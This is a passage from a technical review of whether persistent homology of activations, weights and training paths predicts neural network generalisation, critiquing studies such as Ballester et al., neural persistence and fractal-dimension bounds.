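| Segmentation | 5.43 | 7.07 | 4.60 |

The published average for midlife on facial action units is 3.83, but the two values behind it, 4.02 and 5.78, average 4.90. Adding life to midlife therefore made the predictions slightly worse on that task. In object recognition, the error with both summaries ranged from 4.92 points for ResNet-18 to 15.26 for AlexNet.

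### Is an error of eight points small?

For object recognition, predictions with these errors are far less accurate than testing on labelled data, although Corneanu and colleagues call the two equally accurate. If a network's true accuracy is 85%, testing it on only 12 fresh images estimates that accuracy with an average error of about 8 percentage points.

The paper also doesn't compare its formula with the simplest baseline, which is to guess the average gap every time. The reported correlations allow a rough estimate of the improvement. Midlife has an average correlation of 0.82 with the gap, and life has one of −0.76. A predictor with a correlation of 0.82 reduces the typical error by about 43% compared with guessing the average.

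Each formula covers a single architecture, so depth can't explain this improvement, but the dataset could. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and networks usually have larger gaps on it. Smaller training sets also tend to lead to larger gaps. A summary that reflected only which dataset a network was trained on, or only the amount of training data, would therefore already predict part of the gap.

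Leaving out an entire dataset is a better test. Corneanu and colleagues did this in object recognition for four of the architectures. The average error rose from 7.2 points with one sample left out to 10.5 with one dataset left out. For the network with four convolutional layers, the error was 22.46 points on CIFAR-100 and 21.84 on ImageNet. On facial action units, the error hardly changed. Those datasets all show faces, which may make it easier to transfer a formula between them.

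The errors with one sample left out may also be lower because near-copies of that sample remained in the fit. For object recognition, the researchers used tenfold cross-validation, training each network on nine tenths of the images. If a "sample" is one training run, as it appears to be, up to nine networks with the same settings and largely the same training images remained in the fit.

The method avoids test data only for the network being judged. Fitting the formula requires other networks of the same architecture whose gaps are known, and the algorithm that Corneanu and colleagues give in the conference version takes a test set as an input. They also lowered the learning rate whenever test performance stopped changing, and left out networks with extreme gaps, which can't be identified without a test set.

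### Drawing 3,000 neurons from a large network

Ballester and colleagues, who include several of the earlier researchers, extended the method to larger networks and tried many more summaries. They used the two public PGDL tasks, Tasks 1 and 2. Their procedure for each network was as follows:

1. Draw 2,000 training images at random and record the activations of all neurons, dropping neurons whose activation never varies.
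2. Draw 3,000 neurons, compute their correlations, and compute the persistence diagrams for dimensions 0 and 1.
3. Repeat the second step until there are 20 pairs of diagrams.
4. Compute each summary for every diagram and combine the 20 values into one by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from them with replacement.

Using only 2,000 images probably does little harm, because the sampling error of a single correlation is then roughly 0.02, though it may be larger for neurons that activate on only a few images.

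The choice of neurons matters more, because 3,000 neurons can be less than 1% of a modern network. Ballester and colleagues give each neuron an importance score, which is the number of images for which its activation is the largest in the whole network. Neurons with a positive score share 2,000/2,001 of the selection probability in proportion to their scores, and all others share the remaining 1/2,001 equally.

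This favours important neurons less than it seems to. Each image has only one largest activation, so at most 2,000 neurons can have a positive score. A sample of 3,000 different neurons will include practically all of them, and at least 1,000 others chosen uniformly at random from the rest. If only 100 neurons ever have the largest activation, 97% of the sample is chosen that way.

The score also makes the method depend on scale again. Rescaling a layer leaves the correlations unchanged but changes how often its neurons have the largest activation. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore yield different samples of neurons, and so different persistence diagrams.

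Averaging over 20 samples reduces random variation but does not recover the diagram of the full network. Of the six pairs we can draw from the four neurons in the ring, four are neighbours at distance 0.4 and two are opposite each other at distance 0.7. The average death in dimension 0 is therefore 0.5 for samples of two neurons, compared with 0.4 for the full ring. Samples of three neurons never contain the loop. Drawing 3,000 neurons also leaves out a larger share of a large network than of a small one, so the summaries may partly depend on how many neurons a network has.

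*Sampling methods for activation correlation graphs to predict neural network generalization* (Carpay, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Barcelona, compared several ways of choosing the neurons. They include random sampling with and without stratification (drawing separately from groups of neurons), three importance scores similar to those used for pruning networks, and k-means++. K-means++ picks neurons one at a time and favours those far from the ones already chosen, so it should tend to avoid near-duplicates and raise the average death in dimension 0. Carpay reports that some of these methods gave highly accurate predictions of the generalisation gap. Escalera and Ballester supervised the thesis, so it is not an independent replication.

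### The scores on two PGDL tasks

Ballester and colleagues tested 11 combinations of summaries, each for dimension 0, dimension 1 and both together. They randomly split the networks of a task into two halves five times. For each split, they fitted a linear formula to one half, computed $R^2$ on the other, and then swapped the halves. They evaluated the entries of the three leading PGDL teams in the same way.

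| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence summaries (best for each task) | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Interpex (clusters and mixed images) | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always Generalize (altered images) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| BrAIn (graphs of similar examples) | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The persistence summaries came second on both tasks, and of the three rivals, only Always Generalize did well on both. Ballester and colleagues found that, on Task 2, their best summary was statistically significantly better than the entries of Always Generalize and BrAIn, but not significantly different from Interpex's. On Task 1, it was significantly better than Interpex's entry, significantly worse than Always Generalize's, and not clearly different from BrAIn's.

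These values favour the persistence summaries somewhat, because Ballester and colleagues chose the best of 33 candidates separately for each task, using the same $R^2$ values that they report, while the competing measures had one candidate each. The best candidate on Task 1 consists of the averages and standard deviations of births and deaths in both dimensions, together with their squares. On Task 2, it is the averages and standard deviations in dimension 1 without squares, which reaches only 0.37 on Task 1. If the same candidate had to be used for both tasks, the averages, standard deviations and their squares in dimension 1 would give 0.43 on Task 1 and 0.92 on Task 2.

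On the other hand, the formulas have many coefficients for such small pools. Each fit used only 48 networks, and the formula for Task 1 has 13 coefficients, because births in dimension 0 are always 0 and contribute nothing. A competing formula has only two. Fitting so many coefficients to so few networks usually lowers the score on the other half, so a larger pool might give a higher $R^2$.

Summaries that concentrate on long lifetimes did worse than averages and standard deviations. One of them lists the ten longest lifetimes. Another, persistence entropy, measures how evenly the total lifetime is spread over the pieces or loops. If lifetime $\ell_i$ is a share $\ell_i/L$ of the total $L$, the entropy is

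$$-\sum_i \frac{\ell_i}{L}\log_2\frac{\ell_i}{L}.$$

Four loops with equal lifetimes have an entropy of 2, whether each lasts 0.3 or 0.03 and regardless of the threshold at which each is born. Entropy therefore doesn't measure the overall strength of the correlations. A third summary, which encodes the diagram as a polynomial and keeps ten of its coefficients, was also among the worst.

This result is unusual because people who use topological data analysis often treat short-lived features as noise and long-lived ones as the true shape of the data. Ballester and colleagues conclude that short-lived features matter here. The result may also mean that the topology matters less than the general level of the correlations, which the averages measure.

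### Depth reverses the slope

When Ballester and colleagues plotted the gap against the average death and against the standard deviation of deaths, the networks clustered neatly by depth. The clusters corresponded to one or three convolutional blocks on Task 1, and to six, nine or twelve convolutional layers on Task 2. The researchers also say that depth strongly influences the gap. A linear formula could therefore score well by inferring a network's depth from its diagrams, even though counting the layers gives the depth directly.

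The journal version of the paper, by Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2024), reports that on Task 2, networks with higher average deaths have smaller gaps than others of the same depth, but larger gaps when networks of all depths are compared together.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It also occurred in the four-network example used earlier to compare scores, where the summary rose with the gap overall but ranked networks of equal depth in reverse order.

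The real formulas combine several statistics, which together may indicate a network's depth and make it possible to correct for it. But the paper reports no baseline that uses depth alone, so an $R^2$ of 0.93 does not show how much the diagrams add to what depth already predicts. Task 2 has 54 networks, one for each combination of three depths, three dropout rates, two strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes. It would be easy to compute CMI, or to fit a formula to these settings first and then check whether adding the persistence summaries improves it.

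Among networks of equal depth, Ballester and colleagues report for both tasks that higher average deaths and lower standard deviations go with better performance. This is some evidence that the diagrams contain information beyond depth. However, networks of equal depth still differ in dropout, weight decay and batch size. Dropout could plausibly affect both the correlations between neurons and the generalisation gap, in which case the diagrams might only indicate which networks used it.

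The diagrams also depended little on which images were used to compute them. Ballester and colleagues computed separate diagrams from the test images of each class, and these mostly resembled the diagrams for all classes together. The researchers take this as a sign that the method is robust when some classes have more images than others. The similarity would also be expected if the diagrams mostly reflected the network's design.

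### Do less redundant neurons generalise better?

Ballester and colleagues explain their results by redundancy. If the deaths in dimension 0 are high, the neurons are only weakly correlated, so the network has learned more distinct features. This gives it more expressive power, which should help it generalise. They interpret high deaths in dimension 1 in the same way, because these mean that neurons on opposite sides of a loop have learned different things.

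The last step of the argument, from expressive power to generalisation, is weak. Every PGDL network classifies at least 99% of its training images correctly, so they all have enough expressive power to fit the data. A network also needs expressive power to memorise random labels. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a network on shuffled digit labels, its later layers had a higher intrinsic dimension than with true labels. Intrinsic dimension and correlation are different measurements, but this result suggests that less redundancy can accompany memorisation as well as generalisation.

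The earlier results of Corneanu and colleagues also seem to suggest the opposite. In their networks, a larger gap went with a higher midlife and a shorter life. The average birth is midlife minus half of life, so in the networks that generalised worse, loops formed at higher thresholds on average, which means the neurons along them were less correlated. The average death is midlife plus half of life, so it could still have been lower in these networks, but only if life fell by more than twice as much as midlife rose.

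The two studies may disagree because Corneanu and colleagues combined several datasets for each architecture, which could reverse a relation just as combining several depths did on Task 2. Another possibility is that they used their formula as printed, with the correlation itself as the distance, which would connect the least correlated neurons first. A low midlife would then mean weak correlations, and the two studies would agree. Their text says that highly correlated neurons connect, so the formula is probably a mistake in notation, but it makes the direction of their main result less certain.

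Changing the redundancy during training is a more direct test than comparing finished networks. The journal version of Ballester and colleagues' paper summarises a 2023 experiment of this kind by three of the same researchers. They added terms to the training loss that weaken the strongest correlations between neurons but keep some redundancy. They report that these terms reduced the generalisation gap more than several common regularisers did.

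These experiments support the redundancy explanation better than any correlation across a pool of networks, because the researchers changed the correlations between neurons directly. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept, though. The aim of keeping some redundancy also fits poorly with the idea that less redundancy is always better. The experiments support the use of topology only if the topological terms work better than a plain penalty on correlations.

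### Would plain correlations do as well?

In dimension 0, persistent homology amounts to a much older construction, the minimum spanning tree. This is the set of lines that connects all the neurons with the smallest total length, where a line's length is the distance between the two neurons it joins. Ballester and colleagues note that the deaths in dimension 0 are exactly the lengths of the tree's lines. For the ring, the tree has three lines of length 0.4.

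If no two distances are equal, the tree contains the line from each neuron to its most correlated partner. At most two neurons can share such a line, so at least half of the tree's lines connect a neuron to its most correlated partner. The average death in dimension 0 will therefore usually be close to the average distance from each neuron to that partner, which can be computed without topology.

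Loops contain information that a list of correlations does not. The ring's six distances, four of 0.4 and two of 0.7, can be rearranged so that both long distances involve neuron 1. Neuron 1 is now 0.7 from neurons 2 and 3 and 0.4 from neuron 4, and the other three neurons are all 0.4 from each other. At threshold 0.4, neurons 2, 3 and 4 form a filled triangle with neuron 1 attached to it by a line, so there is no open loop. The average correlation, its standard deviation and the deaths in dimension 0 are the same as for the ring, so only dimension 1 distinguishes the two arrangements.

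Dimension 1 was more useful. The top three summaries on each task all include it, and the best one on Task 2 uses only dimension 1. This is the strongest evidence that topology adds something. But the average birth and death of the loops also change when all correlations strengthen or weaken together. If every correlation in the ring fell by 0.05, the loop would be born at 0.45 and die at 0.75. Its midlife would rise from 0.55 to 0.60, while its lifetime would stay at 0.3. Births, deaths and midlives therefore partly measure the general strength of the correlations. Lifetimes measure the arrangement more directly, but the summaries built on the longest lifetimes predicted poorly.

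A fair test would compare the persistence summaries with a few simple statistics from the same 3,000 neurons, such as the mean and standard deviation of the correlations and the average of each neuron's strongest correlation. Ballester and colleagues compare their summaries with the PGDL entries but not with such statistics. The comparison would take almost no extra computation, because the method already computes all the correlations before it searches for loops.

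## Persistent homology of data, weights and training paths

Persistent homology can describe any set of items with a measure of how close they are to each other, so researchers have applied it to more than neurons. The persistent homology of the input point cloud shows how a network rearranges its examples from layer to layer. The persistent homology of the weights describes how strongly neurons are connected, and computing it requires no data. Researchers can also apply the method to a training path, in which each point is the network's full set of weights at one moment in training. Of these three objects, only the input point cloud consists of activations, and a result about one doesn't apply to the others.

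### Holes that disappear from layer to layer

*Topology of deep neural networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) counted the connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in a class's data at every layer. These counts are called Betti numbers, and their sum is the topological complexity. A disc has complexity 1 (one piece), and a ring has complexity 2 (one piece and one loop).

Two concentric circles with radii 1 and 2 show why a network might need to change these numbers. No straight line separates the circles. But folding the plane by replacing $(x, y)$ with $(|x|, |y|)$ turns each circle into a quarter arc without a loop. On the inner arc, $x + y$ is at most 1.42, and on the outer arc it is at least 2, so the line $x + y = 1.7$ separates them. Four ReLU neurons are enough for this fold, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

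Naitzat and colleagues built three artificial datasets with known shapes: nine discs that fill the holes of a larger disc, nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, and nine sets of nested spheres and balls. They trained at least 30 networks of each design, with four to ten layers, until the networks made no training errors and had a test error of about 0.01%. They measured distance at each layer by connecting each point to its nearest neighbours and counting the steps between points. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by 10 leaves each point's neighbours the same, so this distance avoids the simplest form of the rescaling problem, although rescaling a single neuron's activations can still change it.

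In nearly all cases, each class ended up as a single piece without holes. Complexity fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero, was in between. The early layers mostly changed distances, and the later layers removed most of the holes. In shallower networks, the last few layers removed nearly all of them.

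They then repeated the measurements on real data, including MNIST, where networks with ten layers of ten neurons learned to tell one digit from the others. The table shows the topological complexity of the digit 0 for three choices of the maximum distance at which two points count as connected.

| Function | Distance | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
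| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaky ReLU, ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The digit's complexity falls sharply at the shortest distance, but at the longest it is 1 from the start, so there is nothing to simplify. The researchers knew the true shape of the artificial datasets and could choose the distance that recovered it, but nobody knows which row shows the true shape for real images.

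Naitzat and colleagues explain the difference between the activation functions by whether they can change topology. ReLU can collapse many points into one. Tanh has a continuous inverse, so it can't remove a hole in exact arithmetic, and they attribute the observed changes to rounding errors. Leaky ReLU also has a continuous inverse and never flattens out, but complexity fell almost as fast with it as with ReLU. A simpler explanation is that the counts come from a finite sample, so a network can push two pieces of a class close enough to count as one without joining them. The counts therefore partly reflect distances, which any of these functions can change.

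### Why near-perfect networks can't settle the question

These experiments reveal little about why one network generalises better than another, because the networks trained on artificial data all had a test error of about 0.01%. This leaves no differences in the generalisation gap for topology to predict. If anything, the results suggest that the speed of simplification matters little for the gap on these tasks, since tanh and ReLU networks simplified the data at very different speeds but had nearly the same test error.

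The shape of the final layer's activations is also uninformative about generalisation, because a network that had memorised random labels would gather each class into a tight clump too. Its intermediate layers might look different, but testing this would require many networks trained on the same data with different generalisation gaps. Such a test is unattractive because computing the topology is slow. Training one of the networks on artificial data took at most 10 minutes, while computing a single Betti number in a layer of 50 neurons took up to 30 minutes.

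The experiments are more relevant to whether a network can fit its training data than to whether it generalises. Shallow or narrow networks often failed to reach high accuracy, which is consistent with the idea that complicated shapes take many layers to untangle.

### Pulling each class together during training

Researchers can change the shape of the activations, rather than just observe it, to see whether generalisation improves. In *Topologically Densified Distributions*, Hofer, Graf and colleagues (2020) did this in the last hidden layer, with very small training sets.

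They call a set of points $\beta$-connected if all its deaths in dimension 0 are below $\beta$. In other words, one can get from any point to any other in jumps shorter than $\beta$. Their argument concerns new examples of a class. Let $M$ be a region around the activations of the training examples, and suppose it contains a share $p$ of all examples of the class. Widening $M$ by $\beta$ in every direction gives a larger region with a share $q$. Now draw $b$ new examples. If some land in $M$, some land outside the larger region and none land in between, they can't be $\beta$-connected, because there is a gap of at least $\beta$ with nothing in it. So if samples of size $b$ are $\beta$-connected with probability at least $c$, this event can have a probability of at most $1 - c$:

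$$(p + 1 - q)^b - p^b - (1-q)^b \le 1 - c$$

The first term is the probability that no example lands in between, and the other two remove the cases where all the examples land on the same side. Suppose $M$ contains 10% of the class and $b$ is 16. The larger region must then contain at least 23% of the class if $c$ is 0.9, and just over a third if $c$ is 0.99. Connected classes are therefore concentrated around their training examples. If the network classifies the whole larger region correctly, it classifies at least this share of new examples correctly.

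Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that the larger region may cross the decision boundary, in which case concentration doesn't help, and that $p$ is unknown and may be tiny if the training examples are unrepresentative.

To encourage connectedness, they build each training batch from eight groups of 16 images, each from a single class, and add the penalty

$$\sum_{d} |d - \beta|$$

over all deaths $d$ in dimension 0 within each group. The theory only requires deaths below $\beta$, but also penalising deaths that are too small worked better, which they can't formally explain. Rescaling may be part of the reason, since a network could satisfy a one-sided penalty simply by shrinking the whole layer.

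The table shows test errors in per cent. The networks make no training errors, so these numbers are also their generalisation gaps.

| Training images | Standard training | Same-class groups only | Groups and penalty | Best of five rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 250 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| SVHN, 250 | 30.1 | 27.5 | 23.3 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 38.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 29.0 |

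For the column with the penalty, the researchers chose $\beta$ on a validation set. For the other columns they chose the settings with the lowest test error, which favours the competing methods. The method still has the lowest error on every dataset, but grouping images by class accounts for part of the gain. On SVHN, grouping alone gives a lower error than the best competing method, and the penalty lowers the error by another 4.2 points. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, the penalty adds only 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

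With 500 CIFAR-10 images for training and another 500 for validation, the method reduces the error from 39.4% to 36.8%. Standard training on all 1,000 images reduces it to 29.5%. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because standard training also requires choosing settings, but it shows how valuable labelled images are when they are scarce.

Like the redundancy experiments, this one changed the activations directly, but it is weaker evidence that topology itself matters, because the penalty ignores holes. It acts only on the edges of a minimum spanning tree, which makes neighbouring images of a class roughly equally far apart.

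### Neural persistence

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, left out the data altogether and applied persistent homology to the weights. For fully connected networks, they proceed as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest absolute weight in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1.
2. For each layer of weights, treat the neurons on both sides as separate pieces and add the connections one by one, strongest first.
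3. Whenever a connection joins two pieces, record its value $w$.
4. Combine the recorded values into one number for the layer, and average over the layers.

The number for a layer is its neural persistence,

$$\mathrm{NP} = \Big(\sum_w (1-w)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

which one divides by the square root of the number of recorded values to make layers of different sizes comparable. It is high when a few connections are much stronger than the rest. The calculation is fast because it ignores loops.

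Neural persistence divides the size of each weight by the largest in the network, which is 3 in the mango network. The output layer connects three hidden neurons to two scores. Its pieces join at values of 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which gives a normalised neural persistence of 0.69. All the weights in the first layer have size 1, so its four values are each 1/3 and its normalised neural persistence is 0.67. The average for the network is 0.68.

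Rieck and colleagues point out that dividing by the largest weight makes the measure independent of scale. That holds if we multiply all the network's weights by the same factor, but not if we rescale one layer and compensate in the next. If we multiply the mango network's middle layer by 10 and divide the output weights by 10, the first layer's neural persistence falls to 0 and the output layer's rises to 0.99. The average drops from 0.68 to 0.49, although the network gives the same answers.

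On MNIST, networks trained with dropout or batch normalisation had higher neural persistence than networks trained without them, and the increase was larger for dropout. Test accuracy followed the same pattern. Ballester and colleagues take this to suggest that, for a fixed architecture, higher neural persistence means better generalisation. But comparing three ways of training can't separate the effect of neural persistence from other effects of dropout.

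The main application is early stopping, ending training before the network starts to overfit. Developers usually stop when the loss on a validation set has not improved for a set number of epochs (passes through the training data). Rieck and colleagues stop when neural persistence has not increased for that long, which frees the validation examples for training. On Fashion-MNIST, across 625 combinations of waiting time and earliest stopping time, their rule stopped half an epoch earlier on average and reduced accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. They report that the method would need more work for convolutional networks.

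Early stopping is easier than predicting generalisation because it only requires comparing a network with its own earlier states. Neural persistence can therefore work as a stopping criterion even if it doesn't predict which of two trained networks has the larger generalisation gap.

### Shuffled weights give almost the same answer

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) examined what neural persistence measures. The recorded values include every neuron's strongest connection, so neural persistence depends mostly on the largest weight in each row and column of the weight matrix. These maxima depend on how much the weights vary and where the large weights are. If the large weights all belong to a few neurons, the remaining neurons have only weak connections.

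Girrbach and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix to separate the effect of the weights' variance from that of their arrangement. Shuffling preserves the variance but destroys any pattern in how strong connections are distributed among the neurons. If neural persistence hardly changes, it can't have depended on that pattern.

They trained networks with two to four layers of weights on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), with 20 networks per design. They also trained linear classifiers, which have only one layer. The results depended on the position of the layer:

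- In linear classifiers, shuffling changed neural persistence a lot. Their large weights belong to the informative pixels, so their position matters. Among classifiers trained on the same dataset, where the informative pixels are the same, the logarithm of the variance explained about 99% of the variation in neural persistence.
- In deeper networks, shuffling usually affected the layer that receives the image. A statistical test found a difference in 60 of 72 cases.
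- In all later layers, the test found no difference. Most changes were below 0.02, about as large as the differences between training runs with different random seeds.

For deep networks, neural persistence therefore roughly measures the variance of the weights. Girrbach and colleagues also tried using the variance itself to decide when to stop training. Training stopped two epochs later on average than with neural persistence, with slightly higher test accuracy, and the variance distinguished networks trained with dropout or batch normalisation about as well.

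Rieck and colleagues had tested a simple alternative, a norm of all the weights, and found that it never triggered the stopping rule. They concluded that neural persistence captures information that such simple measures miss. The later result shows that this conclusion depended on the choice of baseline, since the variance is just as simple and works. It also shows the value of comparing a topological summary with shuffled data, a check that would be easy to adapt to the correlations between neurons.

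Girrbach and colleagues propose a replacement called deep graph persistence. They first standardise each layer by subtracting its mean weight and dividing by its standard deviation, which also removes the effect of rescaling a whole layer. They then look at complete paths from each input to each output. A path is as strong as its weakest connection, and each pair of input and output gets the strength of its strongest path:

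$$S_{ab} = \max_{\text{paths from } a \text{ to } b} \; \min_{\text{connections}} \; w$$

If one path has connections of 0.9 and 0.2 and another has 0.5 and 0.4, the value is 0.4. Neural persistence computed on this single table no longer follows the variance of the weights. A version that includes activations also helps detect corrupted images, but deep graph persistence is no better than neural persistence as a stopping rule. The researchers conclude that generalisation, and even convergence, remain difficult to assess from the weights alone.

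### Would anything that settles down do as well?

Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues also use only the weights, but they measure how the persistence diagram changes during training. After every batch, they compute a diagram in dimensions 0 to 3 and its distance from the previous one. They then correlate the running total of these distances with validation accuracy, using 20 points in time for each correlation.

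| Dataset | Fully connected network | On top of frozen convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.89 | – |
| Reuters news texts | 0.62 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

Three of the six average correlations are not above 0.8, although the paper describes them all as above it. The paper also lists identical values, to four decimals, for two measures of the distance between diagrams, so one set is probably a copying error.

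A more serious problem is that a running total can only rise. Validation accuracy usually rises during training too, quickly at first and then more slowly, and any two curves of this kind correlate strongly. If accuracy closes 20% of the remaining gap to its final level each epoch, its correlation with the epoch number over 20 epochs is 0.88, about the same as the topological result on MNIST. A total that levels off can correlate with accuracy even more strongly. If accuracy closes 40% of its remaining gap each epoch and an unrelated total closes 20%, their correlation is 0.94.

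Almost any quantity that settles during training would probably give similar results, including the plain distance between the weights before and after each batch. Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues don't report this comparison, though it would have added almost no time to the roughly seven days their experiments took on two graphics processors.

Two checks provide some evidence that the distances follow learning. When the layers had only four neurons each, too few to learn MNIST, the diagrams did not seem to settle. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference. But neither check rules out that the weights themselves behaved the same way.

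Overfitting would be a more informative test. If validation accuracy fell late in training while training accuracy kept rising, a useful measure would have to reflect the difference, but the running total can't because it never falls. The correlations also compare measurements of a single network over time, and its validation accuracy rises mostly because it is learning its training data, so they provide little evidence about the generalisation gap.

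### The dimension of a training path

Another approach treats the weights at each step of training as a point, with one coordinate per weight, so the whole run forms a cloud of points. Near the end of training, the weights usually keep moving because each batch pulls them in a slightly different direction. The hypothesis is that networks whose weights follow a simpler path generalise better. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal et al., 2021) links the path's complexity to generalisation using a dimension based on persistent homology.

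This dimension depends on how the total lifetime of connected pieces grows as one records more points. If $n$ points fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly, neighbours are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, and the minimum spanning tree has $n - 1$ lines of about this length. Raising each length to a power $\alpha$ and adding up gives the weighted lifetime sum

$$E_\alpha(n) \propto n \cdot n^{-\alpha/d} = n^{1 - \alpha/d}.$$

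On a plot of $\ln E_\alpha$ against $\ln n$, the slope is $m = 1 - \alpha/d$, so the dimension is $d = \alpha/(1-m)$.

With $\alpha = 1$, points spread evenly along a line of length 1 have a total of 1 however many there are, so the slope is 0 and the dimension is 1. For a square grid with sides of length 1, 100 points give 99 lines of length 1/9, a total of 11, and 10,000 points give a total of 101. The slope is 0.48 and the estimated dimension is 1.93, close to the true value of 2. The method resembles the estimates of intrinsic dimension for activations, except that each point is a network instead of an image.

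The link to generalisation comes from covering the path with small balls. A set of dimension $d$ needs about $(1/\delta)^d$ balls of radius $\delta$. If all the networks in a ball behave almost alike, one only has to guard against bad luck with one network per ball. This leads to bounds in which the largest gap along the path grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of training examples. A path of dimension 8 would have a term twice as large as a path of dimension 2.

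Such bounds assume that the loss is bounded and does not change too quickly as the weights change. The path also depends on the training examples, which weakens the guarantee, and an extra term measures how much information the path contains about them. According to *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025), these information terms are intractable and poorly understood, and they can be infinite. Real training also consists of a finite number of steps, and a finite set of points has dimension 0 by definition. The estimated dimension therefore treats the recorded points as a sample from a hypothetical infinite path.

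Ballester and colleagues report that in Birdal's experiments, lower dimension was associated with better generalisation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Metric Space Magnitude and Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Şimşekli and co-workers connected the fractal dimension of training paths with generalisation in 2020, under assumptions that were hard to meet in practice. It adds that in 2023, Dupuis and co-workers relaxed some of these assumptions by using a dimension that depends on the data, and found a stronger correlation with the generalisation error.

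### When training settings explain the correlation

As with activations, a correlation between the dimension of a training path and the generalisation gap may only reflect training settings such as learning rate and batch size, which directly affect how the weights move during training.

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, tested whether measures of fractal dimension based on persistent homology predict generalisation. They found that variation in the training settings confounds the correlation between these measures and generalisation. The measures also failed to predict generalisation for networks that started training from poor initial weights. This is a demanding test because poor initial weights can lead to a bad solution without an unusual learning rate or batch size.

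Tan and colleagues also found that the topological measures show double descent as networks grow. Double descent usually refers to test error, which can fall, rise and then fall again as network size increases. This finding is harder to interpret than the other two, because it would support the measures if they rose and fell at the same network sizes as the test error, and count against them otherwise.

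### Bounds for paths with finitely many steps

Andreeva and co-workers dealt with the problem of finite paths in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024). *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives the version from which their topological bounds start. With probability at least $1 - \zeta$, every network on the path from step $t_0$ to step $T$ satisfies

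$$\text{gap} \le 2L\delta + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N_\delta}{n}} + 3B\sqrt{\frac{I + \ln(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

The gap here is the expected loss minus the training loss. $B$ bounds the size of the loss, $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes along the path, $N_\delta$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover the path, and $I$ is the information term.

The middle term, which contains the geometry, is small. A path with 5,000 recorded steps never needs more than 5,000 balls, whatever its shape, so with 50,000 training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the term is at most 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. In this bound, the geometry of a path of this length therefore can't explain the gaps of 14 and 90 points that Zhang and colleagues found with true and random labels. Nearly all of the difference between those gaps would have to be in $I$, which nobody knows how to compute.

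Andreeva and co-workers replace the number of balls with a finer measure, either the weighted lifetime sum $E_\alpha$, which is well defined for a finite path, or a variant of magnitude, a kind of effective number of points. Two points at distance $r$ have a magnitude of $2/(1 + e^{-r})$, which is 1 when they coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart. With either measure, the bound still contains an information term. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the earlier fractal and topological bounds all contain one.

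*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* replaces the term with an assumption that training is stable, meaning roughly that the outcome depends little on any one training example. The bound multiplies the topological complexity by the degree of stability, which gives the shape of the path more influence. This is an improvement, but the guarantee now depends on how stable the training of a deep network is.

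*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) applied these bounds to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The topological measures correlated very well with the generalisation gap, but the lifetime sum $E_1$ behaved very much like a bound based on gradient size, which involves no topology. The bounds therefore don't show that lifetime sums provide information that non-topological measures lack.

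This is to be expected, because the steps of a training path connect all the points it visits, so the minimum spanning tree can't be longer than the path. If a single weight moves from 0 to 3 and back to 1, the path has length 5 and the tree has length 3. In plain gradient descent, the length of each step is the learning rate times the size of the gradient, so these two quantities limit how large $E_1$ can be. The tree is shorter than the path when the path keeps returning to places it has already visited. To find out whether topology adds anything, one could compare $E_1$ with path length among networks trained with the same learning rate and batch size.

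## The shape of activations in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations. Researchers judge these models by how well they perform on new tasks and by their perplexity, which for a text of $t$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big).$$

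Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10.

### Why the gap is a poor target

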